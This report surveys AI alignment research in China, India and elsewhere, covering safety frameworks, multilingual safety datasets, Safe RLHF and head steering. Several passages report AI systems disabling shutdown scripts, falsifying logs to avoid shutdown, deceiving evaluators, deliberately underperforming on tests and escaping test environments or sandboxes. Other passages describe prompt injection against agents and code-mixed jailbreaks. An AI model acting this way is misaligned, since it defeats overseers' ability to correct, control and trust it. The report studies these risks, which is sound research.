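# AI alignment research outside the US and UK: agendas from Africa, Latin America and Asia

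## What the US and UK research agenda covers, and in which languages it is tested

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and researching how to do so. Much of the research comes from a few organisations in the US and UK: the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, some universities and non-profit groups, and the foundations that fund them. Their shared priorities make up the US and UK agenda. Researchers in China, India, Nigeria, Brazil and elsewhere use the same techniques and often the same models. Many of them disagree with that agenda about which failures are serious and whose judgement a model should follow, and they doubt that English test results reliably predict how a model will behave in a conversation in Hausa.

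### How developers train and test a model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), so it makes up a large share of that text. At this stage the model will continue any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them.

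Those habits come from a later stage of training, which relies on preference data. People, or sometimes other models, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate system, the reward model, to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

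P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a judge prefers the first is one half, and if the first leads by two points, it is about 88%. Once the reward model predicts the judges' choices reasonably well, developers have the language model write answers and adjust it towards the ones that score highly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes and uses a shortcut called Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers, without a reward model.

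The same procedure can teach a model to refuse requests that its developers consider harmful. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built a dataset for this in 12 European languages. They had language models write harmful requests covering 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack, and kept those that two automatic filters both classed as unsafe. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote a refusal to each request, and a copy of Llama with its refusal mechanism disabled wrote a harmful answer. The refusal is always the chosen answer of the pair. The dataset has more than 4,000 pairs per language, and the team checked 1,200 samples by hand.

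Few languages have this kind of data, so researchers often translate it from another language. For tests in six languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used Google Translate to translate 100 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of English preference pairs from Peking University. The tests in the other languages therefore rely on the English set's judgments about what is harmful.

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether a model can cause harm, or tends to. To test ability, evaluators set the model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and try to get its best performance, switching off its refusals if necessary. To test tendency, they watch how the model behaves when someone makes a harmful request, or when it has a chance to deceive its user. One common measure of tendency is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.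 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats ability and tendency separately when it discusses sabotage by AI systems. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer can base its safety argument largely on the limits of what a model can do. Later it will probably also need evidence that the model does not tend to deceive or sabotage.

Testing a model only in English misses rather little about its abilities but may miss a great deal about its tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. A model that can help design a pathogen can presumably do so in any language it understands well, so a test of ability in English, usually its strongest language, probably comes close to the worst case. Refusal, however, is a habit learned in training, and if that training was mostly in English, developers cannot know how far the habit holds in Yoruba without measuring it.

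### The risks in the developers' safety frameworks

Developers set out the agenda most clearly in their safety frameworks. In each framework, a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, describes which dangerous abilities it watches for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

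Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third threshold covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings that have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation.

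OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) described the last of these as the possibility that models "will self-improve and escape human control". Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI also lists abilities it is still learning to assess, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting it. The framework was still in use in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and work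 out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers largely the same topics. The April revision merged misalignment and automated AI research into one domain, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google also has a category for harmful manipulation, which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes as the misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and addresses it through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political use.

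These lists are deliberately narrow. Anthropic writes that it also considers other risks important and deals with them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, so the absence of wrong medical advice from a framework should not be read as indifference to it. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so a risk that a few companies chose to track can become one that the law obliges others to manage. Deployment harm, meaning harm from a system in ordinary use such as bad advice, exclusion or discrimination, has mostly been addressed outside these frameworks. The frameworks also set a high threshold for severity. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, whereas some African researchers would judge severity by local conditions.

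The *International AI Safety Report* has moved in the same direction. Its 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright. For 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability and described the report as a complement to broader assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The writing was less widely shared. Of more than 30 named writers, only Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, appears to list an institution from Asia, Africa or Latin America. The companies are similarly concentrated. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a US evaluation group, lists twelve developers with such policies, and nine of them are American or, in Google DeepMind's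 case, London-based. The others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. (The list predates the 2026 revisions.)

### How much of the research is in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest count of papers by language. The researchers reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language technology. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and recorded which languages each one studied. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even languages other than English with plenty of text received little attention, and researchers rarely studied one of them on its own. Authors who studied only English often did not say so.

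The gap that grew from 5 to 83 is a difference between two absolute numbers, and in a field expanding this fast it would have widened even if English had kept the same share. The selection of papers probably also biases the result in both directions. Much of the safety work in other languages is described as research on toxicity or hate speech, and a search for the word "safety" will miss some of it. The review also leaves out machine-learning conferences, which are probably more English-centred than a community of linguists. These caveats do not come close to reversing the result.

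*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, a figure that many later papers repeat.

| Languages covered | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 |
| English and at least one other language | 16 |
| Chinese only | 10 |
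| Arabic, Hindi, Korean, French or Swedish only | 1 each |

One dataset covers 106 languages, but by automatic translation from English. The other 143 together cover 31.

Röttger and colleagues started from 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested after appeals on Twitter and Reddit, and found 49 more by following references. This is a sensible way to search a field with no fixed vocabulary, but it relies on English-speaking networks and could easily have missed a dataset that a Chinese or Brazilian group announced only at home. The review also leaves out private data. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models and found safety results for 16, of which 11 relied on undisclosed proprietary data. Nobody outside the companies can say in which languages those tests ran. The count stops at the end of 2024, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource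 Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes newer datasets for Southeast Asian and Indian languages, so the English share may well be lower today.

A shortage of text in other languages seems to explain only part of this imbalance. By the World Bank's figure, English accounts for about half of web addresses, but nearly four-fifths of the safety datasets are only in English. The comparison is rough because the two numbers measure different things. Still, French has abundant text and many researchers, and just one dataset was only in French.

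Safety datasets that go beyond English cover other languages unevenly. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers and found 111 languages in their datasets. Chinese appeared most often, in 22 datasets, followed by French and Italian. About 85% of the datasets included an Indo-European language, and about a fifth included one from the Niger-Congo family, to which Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu belong. A dataset counts towards a family if it includes just one of its languages, so even that fifth may include only Swahili among many languages from other families. Only 7.7% included any language with virtually no digital text. Many of the datasets are machine translations of existing benchmarks.

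There seems to be no published count of safety papers by the country where their authors work. The closest available measure is Röttger and colleagues' ranking of organisations by number of datasets. Sixteen of the top twenty are in the United States. The exceptions are Bocconi University in Italy with 11 datasets, Oxford with 5, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University with 4 each. Bocconi may rank so high partly because three of the four reviewers work there and began with the datasets they knew. Two or three more datasets would move a university several places near the bottom of the ranking, but would not remove the American lead at the top, where Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI have 15 each.

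### What "outside" can mean

A tally of papers by country would be hard to interpret. Lemofouet and colleagues' review has twelve authors, at institutions in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa, the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It would count as Cameroonian by its first author, but could count as British or Nigerian by its last, Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, who lists both Imperial College London and Bayero University Kano. The team wrote in English, as nearly everyone who wants an international readership does. They used Anthropic's Claude to cut 242 candidate papers to 70, then made the final selection themselves.

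Language is also a poor way to divide the research. PKU-SafeRLHF comes from Beijing and is in English, while the best-known study of the neglect of other languages comes from Brown University in Rhode Island and Cohere's research arm. Countries outside the US and UK are not all in the Global South, a loose political label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are rich countries with their own government-backed testing programmes. The Polish group behind the two Krasnodębska papers is outside the US and UK, but its concerns are largely those of European languages.

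Readers can usually establish which problem a piece of research addresses, whose use of AI it concerns, and where its authors work. These facts often link the same research to different places, and an author's nationality doesn't reliably predict any of them. American funders also pay for some of the work done in Africa and Asia, and an institute's address doesn't show who chose the research question.

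## China: control of AI as a condition of development

China has its own frontier models, testing bodies and official catalogue of AI risks, so researchers there depend less than most on priorities chosen in California or London. Chinese officials treat control over AI as what allows rapid development, and have little patience with proposals to slow it down. When several heads of American AI companies renewed such proposals in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposals as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). On a visit to Washington the same month, Xi Jinping said that AI had to remain under human control.

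The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, describes a "development flywheel" in the preface to its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). In this flywheel, innovation leads to wider use of AI, which leads to more innovation. CAICT argues that industry can only keep growing if the flywheel has a "safety core" inside it.

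Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that English-speaking researchers usually separate the two, using "safety" for preventing accidents and misuse that harm society and "security" for protecting the AI system itself from attack. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can cover both, and often much more, including concerns that would probably fall to different offices in Washington. For example, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote in a commentary reported by China Daily (2025) that the government's AI safety framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

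### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework that Wang was describing is now in its third version. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published this version in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework isn't binding, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

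TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives equal weight to development and safety, and in the same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority". Under the framework, regulators should be tolerant of new technology and let companies make mistakes in supervised trials, but act promptly against risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival. The framework sorts risks by source.

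| Class of risk | Origin | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False answers, unreliable safeguards, poisoned training data |
| Application | Mistaken or malicious use of AI as a tool | Agents exceeding their permissions, robots injuring people, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects of AI on society at large | Disruption of social structure, the environment, culture and ethics; escape from human control |

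Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, formally belongs in the last row. But much of what US and UK researchers study under that name is listed among the inherent risks, as a defect of existing models. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of others that recognised a test and deliberately did worse. Some escaped a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it.

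TC260 includes export controls among the inherent risks of AI, citing "individual countries" that use technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. None of the American frameworks lists an embargo as an AI risk. TC260's subject is *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so it regards a country that cannot obtain chips as insecure in much the same sense as one whose models leak data.

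The official language on loss of control has become more urgent with each version. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, replicated itself, became self-aware and sought power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In the 2026 version TC260 applies this principle to agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

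In the preface to the new version, the committee also warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, because models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes much the same process, but also specifies what would count as crossing it. The Chinese preface does not say what people should do once they see the danger.

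TC260 is more specific about agents, and gives them a nine-page annex on risk management. The main text divides their risks into four areas: identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials, redirect it towards a different goal, tamper with a tool it relies on, or plant false information in its memory that distorts later decisions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises a preparatory 90-page report that the committee produced earlier in the year. The report identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

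Much of this activity followed the spread of OpenClaw, an agent that became very popular in China in early 2026. Cybersecurity agencies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the internet regulator and other agencies published guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to let users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

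### Who does the research

In its 2024 report, Concordia counted papers on the safety of large models to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. By November 2025 its database held more than 700 papers going back to April 2023. The earlier counts cover about 130 of those, which leaves about 570 for the following 19 months, or about 30 a month. If Concordia kept its selection rules constant, output roughly doubled again.

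Most of the authors work at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Concordia identified 11 main groups by looking for senior researchers who were among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers. The groups include teams at Peking University, Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft's research arm in Asia and the technology company ByteDance. Alignment was the most popular topic, while few papers tried to explain the inner workings of large models. That shortage was probably less severe than the count suggests, because Concordia left out studies of smaller models, where much of this work is done.

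Peking University's best-known contribution concerns a weakness in the usual training method. A single reward model gives each answer one score, so the people who compare answers have to decide for themselves how much harm a helpful answer may do. Clear instructions for making a poison are helpful to the person who asked for them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues separated the two judgements. Annotators first chose the more helpful answer without regard to harm, then chose the more harmful one, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. From these judgements the team trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, with C above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. The language model then had to solve a constrained problem:

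maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below zero

In practice the team trained the model to increase R − λC, where λ is a penalty that changes during training. While average harm is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers are penalized more heavily. Once harm falls below the limit, λ shrinks and usefulness counts for more. Suppose one answer has R = 5 and C = 1, and a more cautious one has R = 3.5 and C = −1. With λ at 0.5, the first answer scores 4.5 and the cautious one 4. With λ at 2, the first scores 3 and the cautious one 5.5. A developer who fixed λ in advance would have to guess the right value, and a bad guess would produce a model that refuses too much or too little.

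Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model from Stanford. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and judges found the final model more helpful. But the limit applies only to the average, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. That may be tolerable for rudeness but not for help with a biological weapon. The cost model learns whatever the annotators were told to count as harm, and the method would work just as well if they were told to mark criticism of a government as harmful.

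Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences starts from a more distant problem, that of aligning systems more capable than the people who supervise them. One American approach, from OpenAI, tests whether a weaker model can successfully supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that supervision from outside won't be enough. They would keep it, with people making the final decisions and automated tools checking and correcting the system in ways that people can follow. But they also want the system to have motives of its own for behaving well. It would need a model of itself, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and eventually something like empathy. Human values would change as well, as the two sides adapted to each other, which explains the "co" in the name. (Zeng's idea of a moral machine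 also owes something to Confucian and Buddhist thought.)

Some of Zeng's colleagues have tried a small version of this in simulation, based on the story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a valuable water vat to save a drowning child. Their agent predicts how an action would affect its own future, then uses the same ability to predict the effect on someone else, so that it avoids needless damage but will still break the vat to rescue a person. The simulation is much simpler than a system that outthinks its supervisors. It is also unclear how an outside observer could distinguish real empathy from a good imitation, since TC260 already reports models that deceive their evaluators. Super co-alignment is better seen as a research programme than as a method developers could use soon.

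The newest Chinese work studies systems closer to the agents that companies already sell. In early 2026, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that required malicious actions to complete. Eight of the models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs when faced with possible shutdown, and others bent the rules in favor of the party they were serving. Better reasoning did not reduce the misconduct but changed it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with a justification. Because the tasks could not be completed honestly, the results are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

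A team at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, a system for testing AI agents. Hand-built tests are reliable but slow to produce, and a test environment that a language model generates as it goes can become inconsistent partway through. AutoControl Arena uses ordinary code for the parts that must stay consistent, such as files and databases, and a language model for the dialogue. The team found that weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise misconduct as legitimate behaviour.

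### A safety institute that does not test models

China responded to other governments' AI safety institutes by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing organisations, around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA showed few signs of testing frontier models itself.

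Several of the network's members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The network has its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University, and its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Forming a network meant the government didn't have to choose between rival institutes. Singer and colleagues believe that many of these experts sincerely worry about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mostly to get a seat in international discussions. They wrote this in June 2025, when the network was four months old.

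Since then, TC260 has moved ahead with domestic work on standards. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Its published priorities for the year were more immediate, including agents, data protection and services that imitate human companions.

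### What Concordia's risk monitor found

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks the risks of leading models over time. The first version, from late 2025, covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia scored each model on dangerous capability and on safety, such as how reliably it refused harmful requests, then combined the two scores into a risk index. A model's index therefore gets worse if it grows more capable while its safeguards stay the same.

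Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This difference has a plausible technical explanation. Developers can collect thousands of harmful requests and train a model to decline them, as in the refusal dataset for European languages. But an agent can hide its mistakes without having received a harmful request, so training it to decline such requests would not address that behavior.

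In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform weeks before, and changing the tests can shift an index even if the models stay the same. The index also combines benchmark scores, so a severalfold rise does not make a disaster several times more likely. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, and it fits what TC260 wrote about agents a month later.

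### How soon to worry about loss of control

CAICT has proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots are a medium priority because they are common but do limited damage. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks, is "medium-low". CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

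Other Chinese experts want the state to prepare now. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of the groups drafting model AI laws, opposes developing first and regulating later. Zhou wants the law to contain a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily halt the development or use of an especially dangerous system, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led an expert report for the World Internet Conference that proposed international emergency procedures for suspending experiments and withdrawing models. But in April 2026, articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single national AI law.

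Despite their different labels, these positions are fairly close. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and Zhou's safety valve would operate only in an emergency. They differ mainly on how much lead time a government needs. If it could write the rules and build the monitoring within a few months of the first serious warning, it could safely rank a remote danger below a present one. But China has been discussing a comprehensive AI law since 2023 and still doesn't have one, which is some evidence for Zhou's position.

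The evidence has also changed since CAICT published its ranking in November 2025. CAICT based its low estimate of likelihood on the state of the technology, but ten months later TC260 described self-acceleration as already visible. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

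Many people in the field are more concerned with other issues. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes experts and companies who are mainly occupied with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some of them ask why the United States, which has no basic federal AI law, keeps presenting itself as the leader on safety. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, rather than of rogue agents. A guest on the podcast ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that the government had put misuse and control on its agenda but had not made up its mind about them, which still seems accurate.

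### Does "safety" mean censorship?

Critics outside China often suspect that "AI safety" there is a euphemism for controlling what models output. Some of the best evidence for this comes from CAICT, which compared safety benchmarks and found that foreign ones tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focused more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese evaluators check for answers that the government considers harmful to the national image. TC260's framework treats "illegal information" in a model's output as a safety failure, and Chinese law defines illegal information to include political speech. Content rules are also legally binding, unlike the framework's advice on deception and loss of control.

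A good deal of Chinese AI safety work has nothing to do with censorship. CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on topics such as biological harm and malware. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests for power-seeking. Since July 2026, a binding rule has barred companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual family members, which are a concern in other countries too.

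Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different parts of the system. The charge of censorship applies to much of the compulsory testing of public chatbots but to little of the research literature. A single benchmark can test for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, as the Shanghai laboratory's FLAMES does. A Chinese model's high score on a safety test might mean that it won't help make a nerve agent or that it won't discuss Tiananmen Square, so readers need to know what the questions were.

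### The argument over open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's best model on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source.

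The safety case for openness is that outsiders can examine a model and adapt it for defence. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. TC260 also complains that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust.

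Beijing has other reasons to favor open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models support the domestic chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to the Global South. China would have these advantages even if open models were less safe.

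TC260 also sets out the case against open models, which is that users can remove or weaken their safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy once a flaw is found. The 2025 framework had warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but much further behind in safety. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. Closed models have done similar things, but their developers can withdraw them.

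This is a serious problem for an agenda built on human control. A company can detect, interrupt and block an agent that runs on its own servers, as the May guidelines expect, but it cannot do so when a copy runs on someone else's computer in another country. So far Chinese officials have evidently judged the danger acceptable, since they allowed the release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4.

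They may not do so for every future model. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They propose three levels of concern and a permanent centre to assess the models. The lowest level is for weak models or those with restricted distribution, and the highest is for capable models that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands. The Jamestown Foundation also sees signs that Beijing may adopt tiered rules.

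Developers have meanwhile begun to take their own precautions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Users can't switch this measure off as they can a refusal, although someone with enough data and computing power could teach the model the missing material. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so the new one is still far better at hacking.

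## India, Singapore, Japan, Korea and Taiwan: testing in the languages people use

Moonshot could take cyberattack material out of Kimi's training because it trains Kimi itself. Researchers in India, Singapore and Taiwan more often begin with a model that Meta, Mistral or Alibaba has already trained, then try to make it safe for people who use it in Tamil, Singlish or Taiwanese Mandarin. Many of them think this work has to start from local languages and harms, because a test translated from English leaves out dangers its writers didn't know about.

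### The Kharagpur agenda

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) sets out this position for researchers with little money or computing power. Banerjee and Mukherjee work at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. The paper makes three claims about how safety training fails.

The first claim is that safeguards weaken in low-resource languages and under code-mixing, when people combine two languages in one sentence. About 9% of harmful requests succeeded in plain English, compared with about 69% when the group rephrased them in mixed language, and over 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. Mixing seems to shift the model's attention from words such as "violence" to harmless fragments of the sentence. The second is that a model can get a good toxicity score and still give answers that local people find insulting. The third is that corrections made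 in English often don't carry over to other languages. The group found this when it corrected facts in a model in English and then tested it in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

Together these claims make a strong case. A developer who finds and fixes a flaw in English will see the test score improve, but the flaw may survive in Hindi, where the developer has no test that would reveal it. Users can run into it without any clever attack, since many Indians ordinarily write in mixed Hindi and English, and the group saw the same failures in real users' messages. However, the evidence for all three claims comes from the group's own earlier studies.

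Banerjee and colleagues propose steering models' behaviour with methods that take little compute, collecting preference data from people in the culture concerned, and creating a process for communities to define harm for themselves. They also want developers to check every safety patch in low-resource languages.

### How the steering works

The steering method in *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) alters some of a model's attention heads, small components that pass information from one part of a text to another. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand of them.

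The team first looks for the heads that matter most in a language, say Bengali. It gives the model simple tasks in Bengali, such as naming a country's capital, with a few solved examples, and records each head's average output. Then it shuffles the answers in the examples, which makes the model more likely to get the next question wrong. With the answers still shuffled, it puts back one head's recorded output. If the right answer becomes much more probable, that head is important in Bengali.

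Next, the team trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers. Subtracting the original's parameters from the copy's gives a "harm vector" H, which records how the parameters moved as the copy became harmful. The team sets H to zero everywhere except in the output weights of the chosen heads, and subtracts what remains from the original model:

safer model = original model − λH

The number λ controls the strength of the correction. Only about 3% of the parameters change, and Llama 3.1's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 73 to 72.9. The team selects the heads using harmless tasks, so it finds heads that handle Bengali well, which are not necessarily the ones that cause harm in Bengali. The 2026 agenda does not clearly distinguish the two.

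The results are uneven. With one set of heads for all languages, Llama's rate of harmful answers on an existing test fell from 43% to 26% in English and from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On the team's own test, XThreatBench, a small Microsoft model got worse in five of the twelve languages. With heads chosen separately for each language, Banerjee and colleagues report the smallest gains in low-resource languages, the agenda's main focus. XThreatBench is multilingual, but its categories of harm come from Meta's content rules, so they are not especially local.

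### Preference data from eleven cultures

An earlier project came closer to local definitions of harm. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) began with questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They used a language model without safety training to turn these into hostile questions about 11 cultures, filtered the results automatically, and asked seven students per culture to judge what was left. They also asked annotators from different cultures which answers they preferred, and trained models on those preferences. One Mistral model's rate of harmful answers fell from 71.96% to 3.07%. The same model started at only 17.7% on another of the project's test sets, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the questions.

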